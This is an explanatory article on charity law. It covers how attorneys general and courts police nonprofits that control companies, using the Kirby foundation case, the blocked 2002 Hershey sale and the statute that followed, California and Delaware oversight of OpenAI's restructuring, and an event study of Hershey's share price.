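# How state attorneys general and courts enforce charitable purpose when a nonprofit controls a valuable company

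## Who can hold a charity to its purpose when it controls a company?

In the United States, a charity is an organization or a fund of property that must serve a public purpose, such as schooling orphans, treating the sick or paying for research. Many charities own shares as an investment. A few have the power to choose a company's board, and some of those companies are worth billions of dollars. A school trust controls the Hershey chocolate company, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. An ordinary company's stockholders can sue directors who neglect them or vote them out, but a charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to help usually cannot sue it. Enforcing a charity's purpose falls mainly to the state attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, and to the judges who hear the attorney general's cases.

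### How a charity comes to control a company

The oldest way for a charity to gain control of a company is by gift. A founder who doesn't want to sell, or has no heirs, gives the controlling shares to charity, as Milton Hershey did in 1918. A smaller example comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). The F.M. Kirby Foundation received about a million shares of Alleghany, a former railroad holding company, under a 1966 bequest. By 1985 it held 15 percent of Alleghany, and those shares made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. The foundation's president, Fred Kirby, was also Alleghany's chairman.

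Congress had already acted against such arrangements in 1969, when it began taxing the "excess business holdings" of private foundations, charities typically funded by one family or company. The tax was meant to discourage people from using foundations to control businesses. Because the Kirby directors personally owned large blocks of Alleghany, their foundation had to cut its holding to 2 percent by 1986 or pay the tax. Schools and hospitals are exempt, which is one reason the Milton Hershey School's trust can still control the Hershey Company.

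Other charities, such as nonprofit hospitals and health insurers, run the business themselves. They have no separate company and no shares, so nobody asks who controls the business until the board proposes to sell it or turn it into a for-profit (a *conversion*). Still others, such as OpenAI, have created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and kept the power to appoint its directors.

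A charity can control a company while owning only a small part of its value. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each, or $5 billion in total. Ninety million are ordinary shares with one vote each, and a charity owns the other 10 million, which carry ten votes each. The charity's stake is worth $500 million, a tenth of the company, but it carries 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53 percent, which is enough to choose the board. If a bidder offered $65 for each of the charity's shares, the charity would gain $150 million over the market price but give up control of a $5 billion company, so whether the sale is a good bargain depends on what the control was for.

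The charity can also lose voting control without selling any shares. If the company issues 20 million new ordinary shares to raise cash, the charity's 100 million votes become less than 48 percent of the new total of 210 million. A special class of stock can guard against this. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's "Class N" shares carry the power to appoint the company's directors, however small a part of the company's value the nonprofit owns.

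### Trusts, corporations and what their managers owe

American charities mostly take one of two legal forms. In a charitable trust, a donor (the *settlor*) gives property to trustees and sets its purpose in a deed. In a nonprofit corporation, the founders write the purpose into a certificate or articles of incorporation, and a board of directors runs the organization. Trustees generally need a court to change the purpose, while directors can often amend the articles themselves, though not always freely. In California, for example, a board may ask the attorney general beforehand whether the state would oppose an amendment as a breach of charitable trust.

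Trustees and directors are both *fiduciaries*, people who must manage property for an end other than their own benefit. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention. Many lawyers add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purpose. Scholars dispute whether this is a separate duty; the law professor Linda Sugin has argued that it is. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law* quotes the view of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, that a charity's fiduciaries owe their duties to its purposes and not to any particular person. On that view, a director who neglects the purpose breaches the duty of loyalty, so it matters less whether obedience is a separate duty.

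The two forms differ most sharply over self-dealing, as the Kirby case illustrates. As the tax deadline approached, Alleghany offered to take back its shares from the foundation in exchange for American Express stock. Fred Kirby headed both organizations, and all four foundation directors owned large amounts of Alleghany stock. The foundation's longtime lawyer negotiated on its behalf, and nobody hired an investment bank to assess whether the terms were fair to the charity. Delaware's attorney general challenged the swap and asked the court to apply trust law, which almost entirely forbids self-dealing by trustees. A trustee who does it must show both that the deal was fair and that the beneficiaries agreed to it with full knowledge, unless a court approves it for them.

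The Delaware Supreme Court refused, reasoning that the elder Kirby had chosen to endow a corporation in 1931 and that the law should respect his choice of the "more flexible and adaptable" rules that come with one. Under those rules, a conflicted deal can stand if independent directors approve it or if the conflicted directors prove to a court that it is entirely fair. The court upheld the swap because the evidence showed that the foundation had received more than its other options would have brought.

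Judges also give charity boards considerable discretion in ordinary decisions. Under the same opinion, a court may not second-guess the wisdom of a facially valid decision by charitable fiduciaries, just as it may not for business directors. But the opinion adds a condition that has no counterpart in business. Those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and any act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the corporation's powers. Directors therefore have wide discretion over how to pursue the charity's goals, but much less over the goals themselves. Trustees also receive some deference. In the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), the trial judge accepted that courts ordinarily leave a trustee's investment choices alone, but called this "a general rule,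 not an absolute".

The line between charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations is less clear than the Kirby opinion suggests. California's charity statute counts a corporation as a "trustee" if it has accepted property for a particular charitable purpose, as distinct from its general purposes. A nonprofit corporation can therefore hold some of its property on terms close to those of a trust.

### Why the job falls to the attorney general

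A charity has no one with a cheated stockholder's obvious reason to sue. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), an account by state and federal officials who oversee charities, notes that charities have no owners with money at stake in how the board performs, that donors cannot find out how the charity spent their gifts, and that in many charitable trusts nobody has identified the beneficiaries.

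A charity can be left with nobody in charge, as happened in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026). Stephen Marks set up a foundation with no stock, no members and himself as the only director. After he died in May 2022, the foundation gave away about $80,000, apparently because his widow signed the checks. She asked the court to confirm her as director and backdate the appointment to cover those gifts. The magistrate recommended refusing because she was not among the people the statute allows to make such a request, and neither she nor the estate had inherited any stake in the charity. The attorney general, the other party to appear, did not oppose the appointment but objected to backdating it.

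The attorney general's role comes from English law. Traditional law generally recognized a trust only if it had beneficiaries able to police it, and charitable trusts had none. According to The ALI Adviser, the King's law officers policed them instead, under the Crown's power as *parens patriae* ("father of the country") to defend subjects who could not defend themselves. The power passed to the American states. Pennsylvania's courts conclude from it that the attorney general must be a party to every proceeding that affects a charitable trust, since the public is the real party in interest. In OpenAI's case, the beneficiaries whom Delaware's attorney general represents are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

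An attorney general with a limited budget and many other duties is a weak substitute for a body of stockholders. Delaware's attorney general made this complaint in the Kirby case, arguing that beneficiaries should not have to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that a stricter rule would not help, because someone would still have to come forward to enforce it. It added that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted deal in effect ratifies it on the beneficiaries' behalf. Fellow directors can sometimes sue, and donors can in narrow cases, but in many states no one else can.

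### The attorney general's tools

Registration and notice are the lightest tools. Atkins and colleagues count forty states and the District of Columbia that require charities or their fundraisers to register or report. California has a full system under its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act), which appears in the California Government Code (2009) under an older heading, the *Uniform Supervision of Trustees for Charitable Purposes Act*. The act requires charities to register within 30 days of receiving property and then file periodic sworn reports. In the 2009 text, charities with annual revenue of $2 million or more must also have independent accountants audit their books. The attorney general can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration without first going to court, though the charity has a right to administrative proceedings.

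Under the California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General*, once a charity reports a self-dealing transaction, no one, including the state, can sue over it under the self-dealing statute after two years. If the attorney general approves the transaction, no one can sue over it under that statute at all.

To investigate a charity, California's attorney general can order anyone connected with it to appear, answer questions under oath and produce documents, on at least 14 days' notice. The order works as a subpoena. The attorney general needs a judge only if the recipient resists, in which case a court can enforce, narrow or suspend the order.

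Most problems are resolved by negotiation. New York's charities bureau, for example, searched tax filings for nonprofits that had lent money to their officers, which state law forbids. It sent them violation notices and, without a lawsuit, made them recover the loans. The state can negotiate larger agreements when a charity wants its consent to a transaction. The agreement may be a plain contract, like California's memorandum with OpenAI, which took effect on signature and needs a court only if the parties dispute it. Or it may be an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which goes to a judge for approval under the Supervision Act. Once the judge approves it, the attorney general can pursue a breach as contempt of court.

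Stronger measures require a judge from the start. The attorney general can sue for an *injunction*, an order that forbids or commands some act, or for an *accounting*, in which fiduciaries must explain what they did with the property. An injunction matters most when a charity is about to sell a company, because a court can rarely undo a completed sale. In California, the expense of suing is less of an obstacle because *Section 12598* of the California Government Code (2024) entitles the attorney general to recover reasonable legal fees and the cost of experts from the defendants. A court may award the charity its costs if the suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

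Judges are slower to remove the people in charge. The Kirby foundation's certificate required at least three members, who elect the directors, but Fred Kirby was the only member for eleven years. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that he had violated the certificate but left him in place, because nobody had shown that the foundation lost money or that he had profited, and because he had filled the vacancies with his wife and children by the time of the trial.

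The most drastic remedies are dissolution, which closes a charity and sends its assets to other charitable uses, and *cy pres*, a court's power to redirect charitable property to a similar purpose when that property can no longer sensibly be used for the original one. Judges may read "similar" strictly. By 1999, Hershey's school trust had accumulated $750 million of income beyond anything the school was likely to need, and its managers asked to spend some of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children. The court refused because an institute was not what the Hersheys had intended. Trustees often start such cases, but in California no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party.

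Courts have final authority in charity law, as the legal scholar Evelyn Brody concludes in comparing their role with those of the attorney general and the legislature. In practice, though, the attorney general decides which cases the courts hear.

### Notice, consent and silence: California and Delaware

States differ in what a charity must do before it sells or transfers a business. In California, Section 5913 of the Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the usual course of its activities. The regulations set "substantially all" at 75 percent, by book value or market value, and count related deals as one, so a board cannot avoid the notice requirement by selling assets in pieces. For hospitals and other health facilities, Section 5914 is stricter and requires the attorney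 general's written consent before a nonprofit transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit buyer.

The practical difference is that when the attorney general does nothing, the sale goes ahead under a notice rule but stops under a consent rule.

Delaware has no defined requirement that charities in general register or that the attorney general review their asset sales, according to the Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware*. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Delaware*, a scorecard by an advocacy group for donors, counts the absence of registration and audit requirements in the state's favor. Delaware does have a statute on charitable fundraising, but otherwise its attorney general relies on general powers that judges have recognized case by case. Those powers are not in serious doubt. In *Trustees of the New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the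 Delaware Supreme Court treated the attorney general as usually a necessary party to any suit over a charitable trust. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a dispute over who should run the institute, the institute conceded that the attorney general also has authority over charitable corporations.

Delaware does not require a charity to notify the attorney general when it disposes of most of its assets. The Kirby swap disposed of stock that made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. In California, that would have crossed the 75 percent threshold and required notice, unless the attorney general accepted the swap as ordinary investment business. When Delaware's judges were asked whether the foundation's members should have voted on the swap, they held that it was not a sale of substantially all the assets, because a foundation that trades one portfolio for another of similar value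 is still doing what it was set up to do.

OpenAI, a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, was subject to both systems because the Supervision Act also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California. California received formal notice of the final transaction in October 2025. Delaware has no notice statute, but its attorney general had opened her review a year earlier in response to news reports, and she later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. A notice requirement matters most for deals that the press does not report.

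### Price, control and conduct

An attorney general who intervenes may be trying to secure a fair price for the charity, preserve its control of the company, or influence how the company behaves. The Delaware Department of Justice described all three aims in its review of OpenAI. It wanted the nonprofit to be treated fairly in the transaction and to keep control of the company, and it wanted the public safety mission to take precedence over the company's financial interests. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. For example, a charity that sells its whole stake loses control even if it gets a very good price. If it keeps all its votes instead, the company may still behave exactly like its competitors.

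Price is the easiest to check, because it is a sum of money on a particular day and there is usually something to compare it with. In the Kirby negotiations, Alleghany's bankers wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, and the foundation's lawyer wanted a premium because the deal would save Alleghany a lot of tax. They settled on the market prices of August 23, 1985, which a judge could later look up. A hospital or a private company has no quoted price, so experts must estimate one, and they disagree about the number.

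A charity's control over a company has no standard unit of measurement. A regulator can establish the charity's powers by reading the charter, counting the votes and listing the decisions that need the charity's approval, but this doesn't show whether the charity ever uses them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charge is hard to prove or refute from outside, since a parent that never overrules its subsidiary may be neglecting its oversight, or it may have appointed directors whose decisions it has no reason to overrule.

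Even the standard for judging a company's conduct is uncertain. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity, which no accountant can certify. A company's conduct consists of many decisions, most of them made in private, and an outsider cannot tell whether the charity's purpose influenced any one of them without knowing what the company would have done otherwise. Legal authority over conduct is also more limited. An attorney general's charity powers cover the charity and its property, but the company is a separate legal person with its own directors. The state therefore usually influences the company's behavior through the charity's board, or through promises the company makes while it still needs the state's agreement.

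## How did Pennsylvania stop the sale of Hershey in 2002?

In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School announced that they might sell Hershey Foods, as the chocolate company was then called. Pennsylvania's attorney general won a temporary court order forbidding them to commit to any sale, mainly by arguing that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey. The trustees gave up eight weeks after their announcement, while the order was still in force. No court ever decided whether the law entitled the attorney general to defend the charity's control of the company against the charity's own trustees.

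### The deed of 1909 and the shares of 1918

In 1909, Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine signed a deed of trust founding a free boarding school for "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" in Derry Township, which includes the town of Hershey. The deed reserved the trust's income for the school alone. (Courts later approved changes that opened the school to girls, children of every race, and children whose living parents could not look after them.) The first gift was farmland. In 1918, three years after Catherine died, Hershey added nearly everything else he owned, including chocolate company stock then worth $60 million, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008).

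The deed named the Hershey Trust Company as trustee and made the trust company's directors the managers of the school. Hershey's will then left the trust company's own stock to the school trust. As a result, by 2002 the same seventeen people ran both the trustee and the school, and in effect they chose their own successors. In a private trust, a beneficiary can object to what the trustee is doing, but here the beneficiary's managers were the trustee's directors. According to *The Hershey Power Play*, an article written for estate lawyers in late 2002, this was one reason the trial judge thought the attorney general should take an active part.

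The trust had 77 percent of the votes in Hershey Foods but only about 31 percent of the stock, because many of its shares carried extra votes. Its Hershey stock made up 58.6 percent of its $5.9 billion in assets. Nobody could take over the company without the trustees' agreement, but a collapse in the company's value would have wiped out more than half of the school's endowment.

The deed did not require the trustees to keep the shares. It never mentioned the company, and it gave the trustees "full power and authority" to invest in whatever securities they and the school's managers considered safe. Hershey himself does not seem to have thought the company had to stay independent. In October 1929, while he was chairman, the company signed an agreement to merge with Kraft-Phenix Cheese and Colgate-Palmolive-Peet. The stock market crashed days later, and the merger never happened.

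### From the boardroom to the Orphans' Court

The plan to sell grew partly out of the trustees' dealings with the attorney general's office. Its lawyers had spent 18 months investigating complaints by the school's alumni association about conflicts of interest and mismanagement. At a meeting in December 2001, a deputy attorney general reportedly encouraged the trustees to diversify the trust's investments. In March 2002 they voted 15 to 2 to explore a sale, and soon afterwards they hired an investment bank.

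The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on July 25. The trust company said in a press release that it wanted to meet "its fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets of the trust" (quoted in Zehr, 2002, *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant*). Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was also the Republican candidate for governor that fall, came out against the sale within a week. Some trustees felt betrayed. Fisher replied that his deputies had recommended diversifying but had never suggested selling the whole company, and that the trustees had not consulted him before they voted (Levy, *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*).

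On August 6 Fisher met several trustees and pressed them to find another way to diversify. They had already rejected one alternative, in which the company would have bought back some of the trust's shares at a premium. The board spent all of the next day on Fisher's proposals and decided to proceed with the sale.

On August 12, Fisher petitioned the Orphans' Court of Dauphin County, the division of the local trial court that supervises trusts and charities, to order the trustees to explain why a sale should not require the court's approval. The court issued that order, called a citation, on August 19. The citation only required an explanation, so the trustees could still have signed a contract before the judge ruled on the petition. On August 23, Fisher therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep things as they were until that ruling. Every contested ruling in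 the case concerned this second request.

Senior Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on September 3. Fisher's main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey Foods. He testified that a buyer would first eliminate jobs made redundant by the merger and then close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main plant in Hershey, which was nearly a hundred years old. The trustees called their investment adviser, James Bailey, who testified that their portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or university. On cross-examination he admitted that he had never known the school to be short of money.

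Morgan granted the injunction the next day. He barred the trustees from entering into any agreement or "understanding" that would or could commit them to dispose of any of their Hershey shares. The company could keep collecting bids.

### Morgan's reasons

Morgan explained his reasoning in a September 10 opinion, which the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania later attached to its own. To get a preliminary injunction in Pennsylvania, an applicant must show that the injunction will prevent irreparable harm, that refusing it would do more damage than granting it, that it will restore the situation that existed before the dispute, and that the applicant has a clear right to relief.

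Earlier Pennsylvania judges had called the general public the real beneficiary of every charitable trust. Judge Morgan concluded that the attorney general could therefore ask whether a trustee's decision was "inimical to the public interest" even when the deed authorized it. He was concerned about harm to the company's workers and the residents of Derry Township. He reasoned that a buyer who wins an auction usually pays a premium and then has to cut costs to earn it back. The trustees objected that Attorney General Fisher could not prove that anyone would lose a job. Morgan replied that the law had never required certainty, and that he did not have to ignore what everyone knew about recent mergers.

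The harm was urgent because final bids were due within two or three weeks, and Morgan expected a contract a day or two after that. No court could realistically return the company to the trust after a sale, whereas he thought a pause would do very little harm. The trustees claimed they were merely exploring their options, which Morgan called "an affront to the intelligence", since bidders had already arranged financing and toured the plants. The trustees also warned that an injunction would make the stock price swing and might cost the school money, but Morgan left guesses about the price to "the gambler". This was probably the weakest part of his opinion, because losing a sale could be very expensive for the school. Klick and Sitkoff later put the cost to the trust at roughly $850 million.

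Morgan also doubted that the school needed the sale. The trust company argued in 2002 that its portfolio was dangerously risky, but its own earlier testimony weakened that argument. Morgan had told the lawyers before the hearing that he would not be "a passive instrument of the parties" and might consult the records of earlier Hershey cases. One was the failed 1999 request to spend surplus income on an institute. To support that request, the trust company's president, Robert Vowler, had testified that the trust's income had exceeded the school's expenses in almost every year of its history, and that he was highly confident about future income.

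The 1999 testimony was embarrassing but did not refute the case for diversifying. A company can pay generous dividends for eighty years and then fail, and trustees diversify to guard against that. The surplus showed that the school could survive a few bad years, so the trustees did not need to sell within weeks. That was a good reason to grant a delay, but a much weaker reason to forbid a sale altogether.

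The trustees misread the statute when they claimed a *duty* to diversify. Pennsylvania had imposed no such duty before 1999, and when the legislature introduced one that year, it exempted existing trusts. Morgan noted that the trustees' consultant had not known this. The trustees were still free to diversify, because the deed allowed it. Klick and Sitkoff add that older trusts remained subject to a general duty of prudence, which usually calls for diversification anyway.

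Finally, Morgan noted that Milton Hershey had kept the controlling shares in the trust until he died in 1945, and had placed the school, the factory and the trust company in one small town, where local directors could keep an eye on them. By 2002 only four of the seventeen directors lived near the town. Morgan thought this history raised the question of whether a sale fitted Hershey's intentions. He also wondered why the trustees had not proposed selling some shares while keeping a majority of the votes, and whether a one-time premium was "a reasonable trade-off" for giving up control permanently.

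### The appeal

The trustees appealed on September 5, and the Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals in cases brought by state officials, heard argument on September 11. Their lawyer, Jack Stover, called Fisher's intervention unprecedented, Fox News reported. The trustees relied on the duty of loyalty, which requires a trustee to serve the trust's beneficiary and not be guided by anyone else's interests. The deed named only the school as beneficiary. The trustees accepted that charitable trusts exist for the public's benefit, but they argued that the public benefits when the charity carries out its purpose, and that wages and taxes from a company whose shares the charity owns are not part of that benefit. On this view, Pennsylvania gained from the Hershey trust because the trust raised and educated poor children, and the state would gain just as much if the trust held government bonds instead.

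Fisher's office replied that trustees could not run a charitable trust in a way that injured the public. But in its brief, which Klick and Sitkoff quote, the office conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified and that diversifying would be desirable. It argued only that nothing required the trustees to diversify in the next few days or weeks. That was enough to defend a temporary order, but at a full trial Fisher would have had the awkward task of explaining why trustees should keep an imprudent portfolio for the sake of the town.

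On September 18 the court upheld the injunction by four votes to one. President Judge Colins wrote that the judges would reverse Morgan only if he had no "apparently reasonable grounds" for his order. They found such grounds, mainly because a completed sale would have ended the case before trial. Colins called the question of whether the attorney general could block an otherwise lawful sale to protect the public "important", but not the focus of the review. The court told Morgan to decide that question within 30 days.

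The majority was lenient toward Fisher in a way that may have decided the appeal. In summarizing the law, it said he had to show that he was likely to win the underlying case. But it did not object to Morgan's holding that raising "substantial legal questions" was enough if the other requirements were met. Under the stricter test, the judges would have had to consider whether Fisher's theory was right.

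Judge Pellegrini dissented. He agreed that Morgan's decision was reasonable, but he thought an injunction also had to rest on a correct view of the law. He found nothing in the state's probate code that allowed the attorney general "to essentially act as co-trustee or co-manager". He thought the attorney general's power over charities exists to protect the purposes that donors choose, and that none of the precedents Morgan had cited extended it beyond that. In *Pruner's Estate*, for example, a donor had left property for an orphans' home, to go to his niece if the home proved impossible. Her heirs tried to end the trust without giving the public notice, and the state supreme court held that the public had to be represented. The public interest at stake was the interest of children who might have lived in the home.

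Pellegrini also thought the injunction was too broad. It forbade even an "understanding", which prevented the trustees from negotiating a deal to bring to a judge for approval. He would have made Fisher wait until there was an agreement to challenge, because until then nobody could know what harm a sale would do.

### Which side had the better of the law

The trustees and Pellegrini had a stronger argument about whose interests the trustees had to serve. *The Hershey Power Play* explains that *Pruner's Estate* made the attorney general a necessary party to charity cases but did not settle what the attorney general may argue in them. Attorneys general had customarily made sure that charitable money was well managed and went where the donor intended. Pennsylvania's 1997 procedure for reviewing sales of nonprofit hospitals does cover a sale's effect on the local community, but the concern there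 is access to health care, which is the hospital's own charitable purpose. Jobs in a chocolate factory have no comparable connection to the Hershey trust's purpose of educating poor children.

Later commentary mostly agrees. Komoroski, in *The Hershey Trust's quest to diversify*, argues that an attorney general should have limited power to intervene when trustees diversify in good faith under a deed that gives them discretion over investments. In a 2007 draft of its principles for nonprofits, the American Law Institute used a thinly disguised Hershey as an example of a board that may prudently sell. It reasoned that maintaining a controlling interest for the town's benefit was not among the school's charitable purposes.

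Fisher's conduct also suggests that existing law did not give him what he wanted. During the case, he was drafting a bill to let trustees consider a community's interests before selling a controlling stake. According to Levy, he wanted to give lawmakers time to consider it. He would have needed the bill less if trustees had already had a duty to consider the town's interests.

Morgan was right on a narrower point, that a court can restrain a sale even if the trust's governing instrument authorizes it. The trustees had argued that it cannot, because a Pennsylvania statute allows a court to restrain a sale made "under an authority not given by the governing instrument". Morgan answered that this reading would eliminate the long-established grounds on which courts review abuses of discretion. That must be correct, because otherwise trustees with a power of sale could sell the company to a friend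 for half its value.

Fisher's question about control and premium was also a good one, and it did not depend on treating the town as a beneficiary. Permanent control of a profitable company might be worth more to the school than cash. But to win on that basis, Fisher would have had to show that the trustees were acting capriciously, when they had taken professional advice and voted 15 to 2 for a course that most investment experts recommend. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both found legal experts who expected him to lose even the appeal. He won the appeal, where the test was forgiving, but he would probably have lost a trial.

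Pellegrini's proposal to wait for a signed agreement had its own risk, because Morgan had heard evidence that a deal could close within weeks or even days. Morgan could have addressed this with a narrower injunction that let the trustees negotiate and sign a contract but kept it from taking effect until he approved it. The court would then have had an actual offer to examine. Fisher's first petition had requested roughly this arrangement.

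### The bids and the vote

The sale was already off by the time the appeal court ruled. Bids had been due by September 14. The chewing gum maker Wm. Wrigley Jr. Company offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the factories in Hershey open. Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. If every share had sold for the same price, the trust's 31 percent would have been worth nearly $3.9 billion under Wrigley's offer.

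The trustees met at a hotel in Valley Forge on September 17. William Wrigley spoke to them about his company's commitment to the Hershey community. Shortly before midnight, after ten hours of discussion, they announced they had voted 10 to 7 to reject both bids and end the sale.

Vowler said publicly that neither bid was satisfactory, according to Swissinfo's *Hershey gives Nestlé the kiss-off*. Voice of America reported that the trustees said Wrigley's mix of cash and stock fell short of their goal of diversifying. This objection had some merit, since the trust would have exchanged part of one large holding for another. But Klick and Sitkoff point out that the cash would still have left the trust better diversified than before. The objection also didn't apply to the lower bid from Nestlé and Cadbury, which was in cash.

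The trustees were also under great pressure. Residents had held rallies, thousands of people had signed a petition to remove the board, and the chairman had an armed guard at his home after receiving death threats. CBS News cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the board had been close to accepting Wrigley's offer before it changed its mind. The injunction prevented the trustees from accepting that offer that night, but it alone did not force them to give up the sale, because the appeal court might have lifted it or Morgan might have ruled for them in October.

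The vote left the main legal questions unanswered: whether an attorney general may stop a lawful sale because it would hurt a town, whether Milton Hershey had meant the trust to keep the company, and whether the trustees had abused their discretion. No one tested Zimmerman's prediction of plant closings against Wrigley's promise to keep the plants open, because Morgan issued his injunction ten days before the bidding deadline. As a precedent, the case establishes only that a Pennsylvania attorney general with a plausible argument can get a judge to delay a sale.

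### The October ruling and the new statute

A week after the vote, the board's chairman promised Fisher in writing that the trust would not sell its controlling interest without notifying his office and getting the Orphans' Court's approval. The board ratified the promise on October 2 and asked Morgan to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing was left to decide. He agreed on October 16 and dissolved the injunction. According to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*, he also ordered the trust to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" if it ever intended to sell the controlling interest.

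In the same ruling, Morgan wrote that the board was unusually large and that too many of its members were "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve". He urged it to shrink from seventeen members to the original nine and to include more people from Hershey. On November 14 Fisher announced that ten members were stepping down, including all seven who had voted to continue the sale, and that four new members from central Pennsylvania would join.

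By then the legislature had passed Fisher's bill, and the governor had signed it on November 6. The act made two changes to Pennsylvania's investment rules for trustees. The first applies to charitable trusts generally. When making investment decisions, trustees must now consider, where relevant, an asset's "economic impact as a principal business enterprise on the community" where the trust's beneficiary is located. Pennsylvania already allowed directors of nonprofit corporations to consider how their decisions would affect local communities, but it now requires trustees to do so. The act therefore settled, for future cases, part of the dispute that the courts had left open.

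The second change protects a charitable trust's control of a publicly traded company. It applies only if the trust's founder gave it the company, the trust has a majority of the votes, and most of the trust's beneficiaries are at a principal location in Pennsylvania. These conditions fit the Hershey trust closely and can fit very few others.

As first enacted, this part of the law came close to banning a sale. Klick and Sitkoff quote the original wording, which required trustees to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that a sale challenged by the attorney general was necessary to keep the company economically viable. The trustees also had to prove that the sale was necessary either to prevent a significant loss of trust assets or to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose. They could hardly have met the first requirement for a company as healthy as Hershey. Marion Fremont-Smith,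 a leading scholar of charity law, called the act "an unusual degree of interference with trustee discretion".

The legislature softened the law in 2004 by shifting the burden of proof to the attorney general. Under the amended text, reproduced in Justia's *Prudent investor rule* (2021), a sale that would cost the trust its voting control proceeds as follows:

- The trustees must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before the sale closes, and must have the company notify its Pennsylvania employees at least 30 days before.
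- The attorney general has 30 days from receiving the notice to go to court. If no suit follows, the trustees may complete the sale once the 60 days are over.
- In court, the attorney general must prove two things by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that they are more likely true than not. One is that the sale is unnecessary for the company's future economic viability. The other is that the court must prevent the sale, either to avoid a breach of the trustees' investment duties, including the duty to consider the community, or to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose.
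- If the judge enjoins the sale, the trustees cannot go ahead until they reach an agreement with the attorney general or a court lifts the injunction.
- If the judge approves the sale, the court must make sure that state laws on severance pay and existing labor contracts apply to the company.

An attorney general trying to stop a sale like the one in 2002 would easily prove the first point, because nobody claimed that Hershey Foods needed a buyer to survive. The second would be harder to prove. The law requires trustees to consider the community but not to put it first, so trustees who carefully weighed the likely job losses and still decided to sell would have a reasonable defense.

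The amended law also gives trustees a safer way to diversify. They are not liable for selling shares the trust does not need for voting control, as long as the terms are commercially reasonable, the trust receives no premium for control, and the trustees reasonably determined that the sale complied with the law. In 2002, Morgan had wondered about this kind of partial sale.

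## Did blocking the Hershey sale help the charity?

The failed sale probably cost the Milton Hershey School's trust several hundred million dollars, judging by how Hershey's shares moved in the eight weeks when a sale looked possible. Investors first learned that the trust would give up control and then that it would not, while little else about the business changed. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose work provides most of the evidence, used that reversal to estimate how much more the company was worth without the trust in charge. Their estimate covers only price and doesn't address whether the trust had other reasons to keep control.

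### How the study worked

Klick and Sitkoff did an *event study*, which measures how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The method assumes that share prices quickly absorb public news and that, over short periods, the relationship between a company's shares and the overall market stays fairly stable. Suppose a stock normally moves in step with the market. If it rises 12 percent on a day when the market rises 5 percent, the extra 7 percentage points are its *abnormal return*, which researchers attribute to that day's news about the company.

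For the market, Klick and Sitkoff used the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. They looked at the 100 trading days before the announcement and fitted a straight line to the daily movements:

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return

Here φ is how far Hershey's shares typically moved for each 1 percent move in the index, and λ is their average daily drift when the index stood still. For each day of the sale period, they put the index's actual movement into the formula and subtracted the result from what Hershey's shares really did. Three dates in 2002 mattered most:

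| Date | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports the plan to sell | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Judge Morgan grants the injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | First trading day after the trustees drop the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

The last row is off by a tenth of a point because of rounding. In dollars, the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the first date and fell from $73.81 to $65.00 on the last.

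Hershey's shares normally differed from the formula's prediction by about 1.2 percent a day, so the July jump was 21 times the usual size and the September 18 fall nearly 10 times. Because ordinary swings in a single stock can look like a meaningful result, Klick and Sitkoff ran the same calculation on 600 days picked at random from the years before and after the sale period. The July jump and the September 18 fall still stood out clearly. The fall on the day of the injunction did not, since chance alone would produce a movement that large about 9 percent of the time.

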